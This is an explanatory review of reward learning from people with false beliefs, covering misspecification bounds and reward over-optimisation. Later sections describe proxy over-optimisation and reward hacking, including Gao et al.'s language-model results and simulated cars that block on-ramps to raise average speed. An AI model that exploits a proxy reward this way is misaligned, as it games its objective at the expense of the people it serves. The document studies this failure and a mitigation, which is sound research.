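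Bayes' rule would give the probability of every combination of weights and beliefs after the ratings come in, but the exact calculation is intractable. GeReL uses *variational inference*, which replaces the exact answer with a simpler distribution, q, and adjusts q until it is as close as possible. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\text{ratings}, \text{trips}, w, T_H) - \log q(w, T_H)\big]$$

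In each round, GeReL draws samples of weights and beliefs from q, computes the policy and ratings that each sample predicts, and compares the predicted ratings with the real ones. It then shifts q towards the samples whose ratings matched well.

GeReL predicts a rating only from the actions in a trip and the policy the person expects, so a ledge trip that ends in a fall gets the same 0.9 as a safe crossing. Even unlimited ratings can therefore reveal no more than π_H, which is the same for the mistaken person and the gardener. GeReL has to rely on the priors and the list of features to distinguish them.

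If the designer never listed seedlings as a feature, GeReL can explain the gardener's objection to the ledge only as the result of a false belief. The robot then crosses the ledge and tramples the seedlings. A surrogate reward makes the opposite error, which can also come from an omission. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when states are missing from the model, the learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints.

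GeReL also treats the weights and the beliefs as independent in q. The detour data could mean that the person thinks the ledge is slippery or that she dislikes the robot being there, and the stronger one of these is, the less of the other is needed to explain the detour. A q with independent parts cannot represent that trade-off, so it tends to concentrate on one explanation and show more certainty than the evidence supports.

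*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same trade-off in a method that learns from demonstrations. Fitting the data raises the estimated reward of the places the expert goes. It also shifts the estimate of her believed dynamics so that her actions seem to lead to better places. Without an extra constraint, the learner can't distinguish a truly high reward from a falsely optimistic belief about the dynamics.

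### Reversed controls and a coffee robot

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL on simulated people in a 7-by-7 grid, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. In one setting, the simulated person believed that the robot's "up" and "down" actions were swapped, and in another, that all four directions were rotated. The researchers compared GeReL with two methods that assume the person's beliefs are correct: a version of GeReL that they call GeReL−, and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt), a standard method for learning from demonstrations. They also adapted an earlier joint method, SERD, to work with ratings.

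| | Reward error, swapped | Reward error, rotated | Belief error, swapped | Belief error, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 12.61 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| SERD variant | 16.43 | 17.62 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| GeReL− | 26.72 | 23.96 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| MaxEnt | 23.32 | 28.02 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

The errors are distances from the true values. In the swapped setting, both methods that assumed correct beliefs learned rewards that pointed the wrong way. For example, if the reward is at the top and the person thinks that "down" moves the robot up, she gives high ratings to "down". A learner that assumes her beliefs are correct then infers that she wants the robot at the bottom.

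GeReL roughly halved the reward error and recovered the beliefs almost exactly, but under favorable conditions. The simulated people's rewards depended only on closeness to two locations, which made it hard to explain a false belief as an odd reward. Their ratings also came from the kind of model that GeReL assumes.

The second experiment used real people. A robot has to buy coffee and carry it to someone's office. In the rain it can get wet or hold an umbrella, but holding the umbrella may make it spill the coffee. Gong and Zhang showed one group a wheeled robot and another a humanoid making the same seven trips. They recruited 20 people for each group through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 12 in each after removing those who answered too fast or failed a check.

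Before showing the trips, they asked each person two questions on a five-point scale:

| | Wheeled robot | Humanoid | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

In the researchers' model of the task, the humanoid was less likely to spill, but people believed it was more likely to. They also cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. Because both beliefs and objectives differed between the groups, this is a harder test than the elf trial, where only the text about the ground varied.

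From the ratings alone, GeReL inferred that people thought the humanoid more likely to spill and minded more if it got wet, which matches their answers. GeReL− inferred the opposite preference, probably because people who expected a spill gave the humanoid's umbrella trips lower ratings. GeReL− assumed they knew that the humanoid rarely spills, so it had to attribute those ratings to a lack of concern about the rain.

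The result is suggestive at best, because each group had only 12 people and the p-values were close to 0.05. Participants had also just told the researchers how much they cared about the robot getting wet, and may have tried to make their ratings consistent with that answer. The study shows that ignoring beliefs can reverse an inferred preference in real data. Its only evidence that GeReL infers the preference correctly is the direction of two differences between the groups.

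### What other methods take as known

Herman, Gindele and colleagues introduced SERD, the joint method that Gong and Zhang adapted, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016). Their problem has three unknowns: the reward, the expert's beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics. They assume the expert makes softmax choices, then adjust all three unknowns to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. In their experiments, however, they set the expert's beliefs equal to the real dynamics.

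That suited their goal of learning from few demonstrations. Their simulated expert moves through open ground, where a move succeeds 80% of the time, and forest, where it succeeds 30% of the time. If an expert who knows the ground avoids the forest, the learner can infer that the forest is hard to cross without seeing anyone enter it. But if the expert were wrong about the forest, the same inference would lead the learner to adopt her mistake.

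In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) let the dynamics a person believes in differ from the real ones, but begin with tasks where the learner already knows the reward. They fit the beliefs that best explain her actions on those tasks, then use them to infer her reward on new ones. A single known task isn't enough, because if she is heading for one target, the learner can explain any action by supposing that she thinks it leads straight there. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain very different actions, so that explanation no longer works. The method can also restrict her beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce.

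In principle their method also works when the rewards are unknown, but they found that this usually made the beliefs too hard to learn. In simulation, a SERD variant that learned rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than a method that learned the beliefs first.

The method was also tested on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft at one of nine sites. In the fitted model of their beliefs, the game ran more slowly than it really did. The software used this model to infer where each player was trying to go, then took the action that would actually get the craft there. Players crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

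This is good evidence that the fitted model is useful, but weaker evidence that people believed it. Reddy and colleagues point out that someone may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to think through. Players who simply reacted too slowly might also behave in much the same way. The researchers tested reward learning only in simulation, not in the human study.

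Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, went furthest by trying to learn the planner itself with a neural network. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies directly to this approach, so they needed extra assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, and also that either the learner knows the rewards for some of the tasks or the person is close to optimal. In the second case, the network starts as a copy of an optimal planner and then adjusts.

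The experiments simulated people with several biases, including some who were over- or underconfident about where a move would lead. A robot using the learned rewards earned an average of 89.5% of the possible reward when the learner had known rewards to start from, and about 86% when it started from an optimal planner. Learning the planner helped, since the same kind of network gave 79.7% when it assumed softmax choice and 67% when it assumed perfect choice. But for a simulated person who really was optimal, both learned planners gave about 86 or 87%, while an exact planning calculation gave 98.1%, because the network's imprecision lost more reward than its flexibility gained.

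Without the optimal starting point or any known rewards, the robot in Shah and colleagues' experiment earned 2.6%. Their appendix reports that, on new maps with the same rewards and different walls, this version predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions. The exact planner, which earned 98.1%, predicted only 26%. Both scores are lowered because several actions are often equally good, but a developer who chose between these models by how well they predicted behavior would still have picked the one with the useless reward.

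| Method | How the person decides | Her reward | Her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herman and colleagues | Assumed (softmax) | Inferred from listed features | Inferred in theory, but equal to the true dynamics in the experiments |
| Reddy and colleagues | Assumed (softmax) | Known on training tasks, then inferred | Inferred from the training tasks |
| Shah and colleagues | Learned | Known on some tasks, or inferred on the assumption that she is near-optimal | Part of the learned planner |
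| Gong and Zhang | Assumed (softmax, plus a rating rule) | Inferred from listed features | Inferred, with a prior |

More recent methods also rely on extra data or assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns from behavior with any kind of flaw, but it needs a dataset that pairs behavior with known rewards. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assume the reward is known and infer what a driver fails to notice. If a driver doesn't notice ice, they plan as though the road were dry, which is the reverse of the mistaken person's error.

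One study simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to recover each one's biases from 125 trips. A bias can be inferred from behavior only where it changes what people do. A tendency to ignore traffic cones was easy to recover, but a tendency to ignore parked cars was harder, because the penalty for hitting one was so high that the simulated drivers mostly paid attention anyway.

### Data that would separate them

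Suppose the designer puts a railing along the ledge. The robot never slips, so the railing doesn't change the true dynamics, but it does change what the mistaken person believes. If she trusts the railing, the ledge is now worth 8 to her, and she picks it 88% of the time. The gardener's seedlings are no safer, so the gardener still picks the ledge 3% of the time. A handful of choices is therefore enough to tell the two people apart.

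The railing also helps a learner tell apart the two people from the earlier section who had the same false belief, expected policy and surrogate reward. With the railing in place, both think the ledge is safe, but only one wants the robot to cross it. Making the detour longer would not have helped tell anyone apart, because it lowers the detour's value by the same amount for everyone.

Researchers have studied this approach for experts whose beliefs are correct. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on proofs that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity in a reward. Their learner chooses which dynamics to ask about by first cycling through all the available environments, then asking for demonstrations wherever it expects to learn most about the parts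 of the reward that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

The main results of Villin and colleagues assume that the expert plans optimally under the true dynamics of each environment. If she has false beliefs, the environments have to differ in her mind. Quietly drying out a wet ledge changes the true dynamics but not her choices, whereas the railing changes what she does even though the dynamics stay the same. They extend their guarantees to imperfect experts, but with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal, and a false belief can make that shortfall large.

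People's beliefs also change on their own as they watch a robot work. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modeling flawed decisions treat a person's policy as fixed, and instead studies people who are still learning. In the ledge example, such a change would be useful evidence, because someone who starts to choose the ledge after seeing a few safe crossings was probably worried about falls, whereas the gardener has no reason to change.

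The easiest extra data to get may be the answer to a direct question. Suppose the learner thinks the mistaken person and the gardener are equally likely, and asks whether the ledge is slippery. If the mistaken person would say yes 80% of the time and the gardener 20%, one yes makes the false belief four times as likely an explanation as the seedlings.

Gong and Zhang asked participants in their coffee-robot study about spills, but used the answers only to check GeReL's conclusions. An obvious next step is to give such answers to the learner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would still apply, because answering a question is also behavior, and a planner could produce any answer for any reason. The learner has to assume that people who call the ledge slippery usually think it is. This normative assumption is far easier to defend than the assumption that everyone already knows the ledge is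 dry.

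## How far does a small error in the human model distort the reward?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that a learner must make assumptions about how people decide, and no such assumption will be exactly right. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate human model is enough to learn a mostly accurate reward, but it may be practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

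On the ledge map, small errors in the human model distort the reward only slightly. Suppose a learner knows every reward except the damage, if any, that a person attaches to crossing the ledge. The person attaches none, but she overestimates the chance of a fall. The learner assumes she shares its beliefs about the dynamics, so it interprets her reluctance to cross as damage. Each percentage point she adds to the chance of a fall lowers the ledge's value to her by 1.1 points, because a fall loses 100 points and forgoes the 10 for reaching the goal.

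| Believed chance of a fall | Her chance of choosing the ledge (β = 0.5) | Error in the human model (KL divergence) | Damage the learner infers | Most it could infer, by the bound below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.00016 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.81 | 0.021 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.03 | 1.94 | 11 | 23 |

The third column compares her real choices with those the model predicts for someone with her reward. The ledge is really worth 4 points more than the detour, so the robot still crosses it in the top two rows.

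### A bound on the reward error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that the reward error shrinks with the model error under certain conditions. Their reward function has unknown parameters, θ, such as the damage above. The learner's best-fitting value is $\hat\theta$. If the person's true parameters are θ*, her real choice probabilities are $p$ and the model's predictions are $\hat p_\theta$, then Theorem 3 states that

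$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The average on the right is over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of each choice's probability to curve downwards at a rate of at least c as θ changes. The likelihood then has a single peak, and the fit gets steadily worse away from it.

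With unlimited data, the curvature implies that the true parameters $\theta^*$ fit worse than the learned parameters $\hat\theta$ by at least $(c/2)\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. This gap is at most the KL divergence, because the true parameters fit worse than a perfect model by exactly that amount and the learned parameters can't fit better than a perfect model. Together, these two limits give the bound. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person's real behavior and the model, but this shorter proof requires it only for the model.

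For the ledge, c is the smallest value of β² × P(ledge) × P(detour) across the learner's candidate damage values. If these range from 0 to 11 points, c is 0.0071, which gives the last column of the table. The bound is about twice the real error in every row. Because it applies to the squared error, halving the guaranteed distance requires a model with a quarter of the divergence. The bound also weakens when people nearly always make the same choice, because further damage then hardly changes their behavior and c is close to zero.

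Log-concavity can fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues give a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A learner that sees someone go up could infer either a low θ or a high one, and a small error in its model could switch it from one to the other. Dragan said in a talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, that the assumption is probably not true of human behavior, "but almost".

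### Why the bad case needs an adversary

Theorem 2 in the same paper is much bleaker. It covers any task with continuous actions, any human model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the model's error, however small. In every such case, a person could exist for whom the model's error stays within that limit in every state and for every reward, but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. Hong and colleagues put the squared error in the inferred reward above half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards, which is slightly too strong. If the learner infers the middle of a range, no candidate is more than half the range away, so the squared error can't exceed a quarter of the squared range. The construction still works with a quarter in place of a half.

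In their example, with slightly different numbers, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Her reward parameter is near 0 if she likes low numbers and near 1 if she likes high ones. She picks 0.99, so a learner that assumes softmax choice infers a parameter near 1. But suppose that people with parameters near 0 pick numbers in a tiny window around 0.99, a trillionth wide, a billion times more often than the model predicts. They still land in the window only about once in 1,700 tries, so the KL divergence is only about 0.01. Yet a learner whose model included this fixation would treat 0.99 as overwhelming evidence for a parameter near 0.

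This person is adversarial because someone has to see the data first and then place her fixation exactly on them. She would also rarely produce such data. The theorem requires each recorded action to be her single most likely one, but when actions are continuous, the narrow peak around that action can contain almost none of the total probability. If she picked thousands of numbers, nearly all of them would fall outside the window and tend to be low, and the learner would infer a parameter close to 0. Theorem 3 avoids this problem by averaging over the data a person would produce.

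Such a spike cannot occur in a choice between two routes. With a divergence of 0.01, the real chance of choosing the ledge can differ from the predicted chance by at most 7 percentage points.

### False dynamics and short-sightedness

To apply Theorem 3 to a false belief, Hong and colleagues worked out how far the belief can change behavior. Let Δ be the largest gap between T_H and T for any action, adding up the differences over all outcomes. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of a fall where there is none has Δ = 0.2, since she takes 0.1 from one outcome and gives it to another. With |A| actions and no reward larger than R_max,

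$$\text{KL divergence} \;\le\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta$$

A short-sighted person discounts the future at a lower rate, γ_H, than the γ that the learner assumes. For her the limit is

$$\text{KL divergence} \;\le\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma_H)}\,|\gamma-\gamma_H|$$

Substituting either limit into Theorem 3 bounds the squared reward error by a multiple of the person's bias, but the multiples are very large. In the paper's grid worlds, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the multiple for false dynamics is 75,000. A belief error of 0.001 therefore gives a limit of 75, although the mistaken person's divergence on the ledge is below 2. The formulas guarantee that the error vanishes as the bias does, but the limits are too large to be useful for a realistic bias.

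The experiments are more encouraging. In three 8-by-4 grid worlds, an agent can stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a more dangerous path past lava to a goal worth 3. Each move has a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated that chance and headed for the goal when the waypoint was the safer choice. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The learner had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. For both biases, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. As the false belief got larger, both the reward error and the divergence grew fastest in the same grid. The divergence was therefore a better guide to the reward error than the size of the false belief.

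The same pattern appeared in *Lunar Lander*, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations at a time. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the thrusters push sideways or were still learning to fly.

For the human test, 10 people played a version of the game, and Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of human models, starting with a near-optimal pilot and gradually mixing in more of the imitation policy. The reward error fell as the imitation policy's share rose, and no small model error produced a terrible reward.

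This was an easier test than improving a human model in practice. Mixing in the right answer moves a model straight towards the truth, whereas a researcher who corrects one bias may leave in place another that had been canceling it out. The learner in each experiment also had to estimate only a single number within a known range, so there was little room for very different rewards to explain the same behavior.

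### Why slightly wrong dynamics can still ruin the guarantee

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied much larger sets of rewards and reached a far more pessimistic conclusion. They asked when a learner with the wrong human model still ranks all policies correctly. With the softmax model, the ranking stays correct whatever the error in β. A learner that assumes β = 1 when the truth is 0.5 infers differences in value half as large as the real ones, but still ranks the policies correctly. The ranking can be wrong, however, if the learner assumes the wrong dynamics or discount rate. They added that nearly correct values would "presumably" give similar rankings, but left the question for later work.

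*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that even a tiny error in the assumed dynamics can leave the learned reward far from the true one. It compares two rewards using a *STARC distance*, which first removes any potential shaping and redistribution over next states, then scales both rewards to the same size. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Theorem 5 shows that, for nearly all sensible human models, a learner with any error in its assumed dynamics cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is roughly the distance between unrelated rewards.

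An earlier section described two people who shared a false belief and made the same choices, though only one of them would want the robot on a dry ledge. Such a pair exists even if both put the chance of a fall at 1 in 1,000. The first has the usual rewards and expects 9.89 from the last move. The second is a thrill-seeker who gives 0 points for reaching the goal by way of the ledge and 9,890 for a fall, so he also expects 9.89. A learner that assumes correct beliefs will send the robot across for both. As the belief error shrinks, the second person's rewards must be more extreme to produce the same choices, but such a pair exists however small the error is.

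In Skalse and Abate's example, a robot moves on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it goes straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 point for each of those three outcomes. Another takes away 1 point for going straight right and gives 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per attempt, so anyone acting on slippery ground would treat them the same. On firm ground, where the robot always goes straight, the first reward gives 1 point for each move right and the second takes 1 away.

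Theorem 4 gives the same limit of 0.5 for a wrong discount rate in any environment where actions make a difference. Suppose a learner assumes γ = 0.99 and the person's real rate is 0.98. Adding 990 points for stepping onto the ledge and subtracting 1,000 for stepping off makes no difference at 0.99, because the later loss counts as 990, so the learner can't tell whether the real reward includes this change. At 0.98 the loss counts as only 980, which makes the ledge 10 points more attractive and outweighs even the gardener's objection to it.

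According to Theorem 3 of the 2024 paper, even when the dynamics and the discount rate are exactly right, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behavior can reverse the inferred ranking if the human model is continuous, as softmax choice is. At β = 0.5, someone who prefers the ledge by 0.01 points picks it 50.1% of the time, and someone who prefers the detour by the same amount picks the ledge 49.9% of the time. Ruling out small rewards doesn't help, because a reward can be large in ways that no choice affects, such as a constant added to every step.

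### Absolute errors and reversed rankings

Hong and colleagues' bound is compatible with these theorems partly because the two teams measure error differently. In the second row of the first table, the learner infers 1.1 points of damage that don't exist. If the detour took three moves instead of six, it would be worth 7, only 1 point less than the ledge, and the same 1.1-point error would reverse the ranking. Hong and colleagues' measure gives the same small error on both maps, while Skalse and Abate's gives zero on the original map and the maximum on the new one.

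Skalse and Abate criticize the other measure, the distance between two rewards, because two rewards can be very close and still rank everything in opposite orders, while doubling every reward creates a large distance without changing any ranking. Hong and colleagues admit that better measures exist. They compare parameters instead of performance because the environment where the robot will be used may be unknown during learning, and some environment will always magnify a small difference.

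The two teams also consider different rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of parameters fits the data best, and they treat ambiguity as a separate problem. This assumption excludes the pairs of rewards on which Skalse and Abate's theorems depend. If the value of a fall had to lie between -100 and 100 points, the one-in-1,000 belief could hide a difference of only about 0.2 points in the reward for crossing safely. Limiting the rewards therefore makes the absolute error proportional to the belief error again, though 0.2 points could still change the choice between options with nearly equal rewards.

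Skalse and Abate's guarantee has to hold for every reward, so one exception, such as a thrill-seeker's reward, is enough to break it. They point out that a learner could do better if it knew which rewards were likely and chose only among those, as long as the true reward was one of them. For false beliefs with ordinary stakes, the ledge calculation and Hong and colleagues' experiments are a better guide to the typical error than a worst case over all possible rewards. But a designer can't treat them as a guarantee without justifying the limits placed on the reward, and behavior alone can't establish those limits.

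### Errors that are not the person's

Dynamics can also differ when nobody giving feedback is mistaken. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider an autonomous car that learns from demonstrations in a different car. The expert knows how the other car handles and drives it optimally. The learner knows only its own dynamics, T_L, and tries to visit each state as often as the expert did under T_E. Compared with a learner whose expert drove the same car, it loses at most

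$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\|T_L(\cdot\mid s,a)-T_E(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1$$

when a policy that matches the expert's visits exists. Viano and colleagues show that the limit is tight, so no smaller formula of this kind would always hold. Suppose γ = 0.9, no reward is larger than 1 and the cars' chances of skidding differ by one percentage point. The gap between the dynamics is then 0.02 and the loss is at most 1.8, when the most anyone could earn is 10. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 198 and the most anyone could earn is 100, so it is no use.

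Skalse and Abate's objections don't undermine this limit because it concerns the learner's performance, not whether the inferred reward is correct. Viano and colleagues let rewards depend only on the state. If two policies visit each state with about the same frequency, they earn about the same under any such reward of limited size, so the learner doesn't have to identify the correct reward.

The theorem doesn't cover the mistaken person when she guides the robot around the real ledge. She and the robot both act under T, so the gap is zero, but her route is not optimal under T. The theorem could apply if she instead described the trips she imagines, as people in the elf trial did when they drew routes, because those trips follow T_H. Viano and colleagues also propose training the learner against an opponent who makes the learner's dynamics as unhelpful as possible within a set range.

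Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, studied an error that lies entirely in the learner's model. Their agent can't observe the true state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities from its observations, using a learned model of the dynamics and of its own sensors. The paper calls these probabilities "beliefs", but they are the agent's, not those of the people who compare its trips. The paper assumes that these people answer by the softmax formula, applied to the probabilities that a perfect model would give.

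An inexact model adds a new error at every update. Zolnouri and Cayci show that the total stays limited if old errors fade quickly enough. After t steps, the expected error is at most

$$\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\times(\text{error added per step}), \qquad \alpha=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)$$

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between where the same action can lead from any two different states, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between what the sensors might report in any two states. If κ_P = 0.6 and κ_Φ = 0.7, then α = 0.76 and the total error is at most about 4.2 times the error of one step. The proof requires α to be below 1. On the dry ledge map, every move has only one possible outcome, so κ_P is 0, α is at least 1, and the theorem gives no limit.

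These errors then distort the features from which the agent learns its reward. Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on the reward error has three parts. The first is sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The other two come from the inexact model and from a term that keeps the estimate stable. Both depend on the error in the agent's probabilities, and collecting more comparisons does not directly reduce them. When the error in the probabilities is small, these two parts scale with its square root, so halving them requires cutting that error to a quarter.

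The theorem doesn't cover a person with false beliefs, because it assumes that the learner has the right model of how people answer. An agent with perfect sensors and perfect knowledge of the ledge would have no model error in Zolnouri and Cayci's sense, but it could still mistake the person's fear of slipping for a dislike of the ledge.

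## Why can optimising a biased proxy harder make results worse?

When a false belief makes a bad plan look good, better planning makes things worse, because a planner that searches harder for high scores is more likely to find the overrated plan. The damage is limited when a false belief instead makes a good plan look bad. For example, the mistaken person's robot takes the detour and loses 4 points a trip, however well it plans.

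### Three plans and a locked gate

Suppose a robot has three ways to reach a goal. As before, arriving earns 10 points and every move subtracts 1. Plan A takes five moves and plan B takes six. Plan C goes through a gate next to the goal. The person giving feedback thinks the gate is open, so she expects plan C to take one move. But the gate is locked, so the robot has to turn back and go round, and plan C takes nine moves in all.

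| Plan | True value | Proxy value | How often the planner proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 49.5% |
| B | 4 | 4 | 49.5% |
| C | 1 | 9 | 1% |

A learner that assumes she knows about the lock can explain why she likes plan C only by adding 8 points for going to the gate. If the planner never considers plan C, this error does no harm, and the robot picks plan A, which is actually the best. If the planner considers all three, it picks C, the worst.

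Between these extremes, let the planner draw several plans at random and keep the one with the highest proxy value:

| Plans drawn | Average proxy value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.55 | 4.47 |
| 4 | 5.10 | 4.78 |
| 15 | 5.56 | 4.44 |
| 100 | 7.54 | 2.46 |
| 500 | 8.97 | 1.03 |

The proxy value rises with each row of the table, so someone who monitored only the learned reward would see steady progress. The three-answer example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* has the same structure, but its error comes from a spurious score that makes up 40% of the proxy, whereas the error here comes from a false belief about a gate.

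### The same curve in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised language models against these proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

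Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gold score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{for best-of-}n, \qquad R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad\text{for reinforcement learning,}$$

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Proxies with more parameters or more training data did better.

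No false beliefs affected the gold model's labels, which always favoured the answer it scored higher. The proxies were wrong because they were small or were trained on too little data, and more comparisons reduce that kind of error. More comparisons from the person at the gate would not help, because she would keep preferring plan C.

Most theories of over-optimisation also treat the proxy's error as a gap between two reward functions, whatever its cause. Of the results below, only a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang involves a false belief about how the environment works, and that belief doesn't come from anyone's feedback.

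### Why the true reward turns downwards

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the curve geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, and every corner is a policy that never randomises. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, so each reward function has a single direction in which the return rises fastest.

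The distance between a proxy and the true reward is the angle between their directions, a version of the STARC distance from the previous section.

With only two decisions, the polytope is flat enough to draw. Suppose every trip passes a bridge and then a gate, and the robot can use or ignore each one. Using the bridge saves two moves, as the person knows. She thinks that using the gate saves one move, but it is locked, so trying it wastes one. If the robot uses the bridge with probability x and tries the gate with probability y, the possible policies form a square, and

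$$\text{true reward} = 2x - y, \qquad \text{proxy} = 2x + y.$$

The angle between the two directions is 53°. The robot starts in the centre of the square, where it chooses by coin toss at both places, and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Edge of the square | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
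| Corner | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At first the robot uses both the bridge and the gate more often, and it gains more true reward at the bridge than it loses at the gate. Once it uses the bridge on every trip, it can raise the proxy further only by trying the gate more often, so the true reward falls.

The same thing can happen in larger problems whenever optimisation reaches a face of the polytope and has to turn. If the angle between the rewards is below 90° and the starting policy is inside the polytope, the true reward always rises until the first turn, but it is not guaranteed to rise after that. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gains less per unit of distance after each turn on this steepest path, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely later.

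To measure how often optimising a proxy harder lowers the true reward, the researchers generated grid worlds, cliff walks, branching trees and random environments. In each one they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. Across all the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% as they optimised the proxy harder. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't measure how often a person's false belief would have the same effect.

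### Stopping early

If the designer knows that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy, the agent can stop before any harm is possible. Suppose its next stretch makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. Some reward within θ of the proxy falls along that stretch exactly when φ + θ is more than 90°. In terms the agent can measure, it should stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\times\text{length of the proxy's direction.}$$

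In the example, θ is 53° and the proxy's direction has length √5, so the threshold is 1.79. Along the edge of the square, the proxy increases by only 1 per unit of distance, so the robot stops when it reaches the edge. This is the best point on its path, with a true reward of 1.25. If the designer wrongly assumed that the proxy was within 26° of the true reward, they would set the threshold at 0.98, and the robot would continue to the corner.

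The rule prevented every fall in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it has to prevent a fall for every reward within θ, including the many that would have kept rising. If the gate had been open, the proxy would have been correct, and stopping at the edge would have lost 0.25 of a possible 3 points.

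The designer also has to estimate θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest doing this from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expensive expert judgments of the true reward. The first option is doubtful when the people the reward is learned from have false beliefs. Skalse and Abate's theorems, in the previous section, imply that behavior alone cannot guarantee a small θ when the assumed dynamics are even slightly wrong, unless the designer restricts which rewards are possible.

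### Correlations that break

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this observation to define reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

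In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the designer wants short commutes. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, among human drivers, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits.

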